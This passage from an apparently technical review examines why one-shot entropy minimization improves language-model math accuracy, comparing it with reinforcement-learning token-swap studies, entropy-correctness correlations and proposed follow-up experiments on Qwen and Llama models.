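The change improves the test answer only if A is the better choice there too. This may be why training on the wind-pressure problem helps. If the untrained model, like the 1.5-billion-parameter version, usually gets every step right up to the final cube root, then most of the choices that EM strengthens are good, and some may also be good choices in other problems where the model was less sure.

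Entropy minimization could help through changes that don't involve mathematics, such as making the model more likely to start an answer in a useful way, write Python, or finish with a boxed result. The model generates each token based on the text before it, so changing a single token can lead to a completely different answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that the way an answer opens can affect a model's accuracy. After reinforcement learning, their Qwen3-4B-Base model begins its answers with "Alright". Forcing the original model to begin with that word raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%. This increase is 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

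Entropy can also fall without useful changes of this kind. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *ZeroSiam* that entropy minimization can take shortcuts, such as making all the logits larger or pushing every prediction towards one dominant class. The first shortcut leaves greedy answers unchanged, but the second makes the rankings worse. Since test scores fall after about ten steps, the later updates probably make some rankings worse and don't just enlarge the logits.

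### How few token choices reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning can produce a large gain while changing few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token distributions of base models and their reinforcement-learning versions at every position in the same text. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two distributions were almost identical at more than 98% of positions after training with SimpleRL and more than 83% after training with DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distributions at many more positions.

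The team then swapped tokens between the models. The base model wrote answers, but the SimpleRL model's token was used wherever the two disagreed strongly. This changed about 38 tokens per answer, or 4%, and raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to over 25%, as high as the SimpleRL model's score. Replacing about 29 of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to about 8%.

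Most of the new choices were tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At positions where the distributions differed substantially, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. It was already the base model's top token about 30% of the time. This is further evidence that reinforcement learning more often moves a second- or third-ranked token into first place than lifts a token from the tail to the middle of the distribution.

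Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the 120 AIME problems, with a control that bears directly on sharpening:

| Who chooses the token, Qwen3-4B-Base | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model throughout | 10.0% |
| Base model, after the forced opening "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ | 14.7% |
| Same opening, with the trained model's top token at those positions | 18.4% |
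| Trained model throughout | 19.3% |

The two models' top tokens differed at about 4% of positions. Choosing the base model's top token at these decisive positions, which amounts to sharpening, added 1.5 points to the effect of the opening. Choosing the trained model's top token instead added 5.2 points, so changing the token helped much more than sharpening alone.

These results make it less surprising that ten steps of EM can have a large effect, since changing a few dozen tokens per answer might be enough. They don't show that EM changes the same tokens as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, while EM relies on the preferences the model already has. The direct EM loss also resembles fine-tuning in some ways, so its changes could be less sparse.

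### When lower entropy goes with correct answers

Whether EM's changes help depends on how well the model's certainty predicts correct answers. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that lower entropy doesn't by itself imply that the correct answer is more probable.

They propose a condition under which entropy is a useful guide: on average, the steps of a solution that lower the model's uncertainty about the final answer must also make the correct answer more probable. To see how far models meet it, they measured the correlation, over the course of each solution, between the entropy of the final answer and −log p(correct answer). A positive value means that the model becomes more certain as it gets closer to the truth. Some of their results were:

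| Model | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition algebra (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 0.68 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.50 | −0.54 |

Instruction tuning usually strengthened the correlation, and harder problems usually weakened it. If Gao and colleagues used the Llama base model, its low correlation values fit the small benefit that Llama gets from EM.

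Other results fit this explanation less well. Instruction-tuned models have some of the highest correlations, yet EM didn't improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overall. EM probably helps only when a model's certainty is a reliable guide to correctness and the model has room to improve. The strongly negative correlation for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH is harder to explain, because this is the smaller version of the model that EM helped most. If the 7-billion-parameter version also has a negative correlation, its gain on MATH500 more likely came from answer format or other output patterns than from certainty about the mathematics.

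The comparison is indirect because these correlations concern uncertainty about the final answer, while EM lowers token entropy. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also leave open whether changing a model's entropy can improve its reasoning.

One experiment did find gains from selecting for certainty. In *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026) had small instruction-tuned models propose several versions of each reasoning step and kept the one with the highest self-certainty. This matched or beat greedy decoding on MATH500, even with only two versions per step. Self-certainty was higher in correct solutions than in wrong ones from the earliest steps, and applying the selection to only the first three steps produced most of the gain.

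The method can beat greedy decoding because it compares whole steps, so it can choose a step whose first token isn't the most probable. Its success supports the premise that a model's certainty contains useful information. But the method compares alternatives at every step of the test problem, which one-shot EM never does.

### Which predictions researchers have tested on one-shot EM

Most of this evidence comes from other methods and models. The main predictions of the sharpening account stand as follows:

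| Prediction | Evidence for one-shot EM | Evidence from other work |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models do best at low evaluation temperatures | Gao and colleagues found this over 16 seeds | Models trained with reinforcement learning often show the opposite |
| Correct answers are more probable than wrong ones before training | Gao and colleagues assume it | Huang and colleagues found it in several instruction-tuned models |
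| Training changes the top token at some positions | The benchmark scores imply it, but there are no published counts | The Qwen Pilot Team measured it for reinforcement learning |
| A small share of tokens produces most of the gain | No published test | Two teams found this for reinforcement learning |

A token-swapping experiment would be the most useful next step. Researchers could have Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer the MATH500 problems without EM training, but substitute the EM-trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ. They could then limit the swaps to the opening, the middle of the solution or the final answer. If swaps near the end recovered most of the accuracy gain from EM, the training would mainly be teaching the model to finish its solutions. If swaps in the middle recovered most of the gain, the training would be changing how the model solves the problem.

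A second comparison could use Agarwal and colleagues' EM-INF, which doesn't change the weights. It adjusts the logits at each position separately, so it can make the most probable token more probable but can't replace it with another. Any advantage of one-shot EM over EM-INF on the same model, with the same prompt and grader, would therefore be a direct estimate of how much the changes to shared weights contribute.
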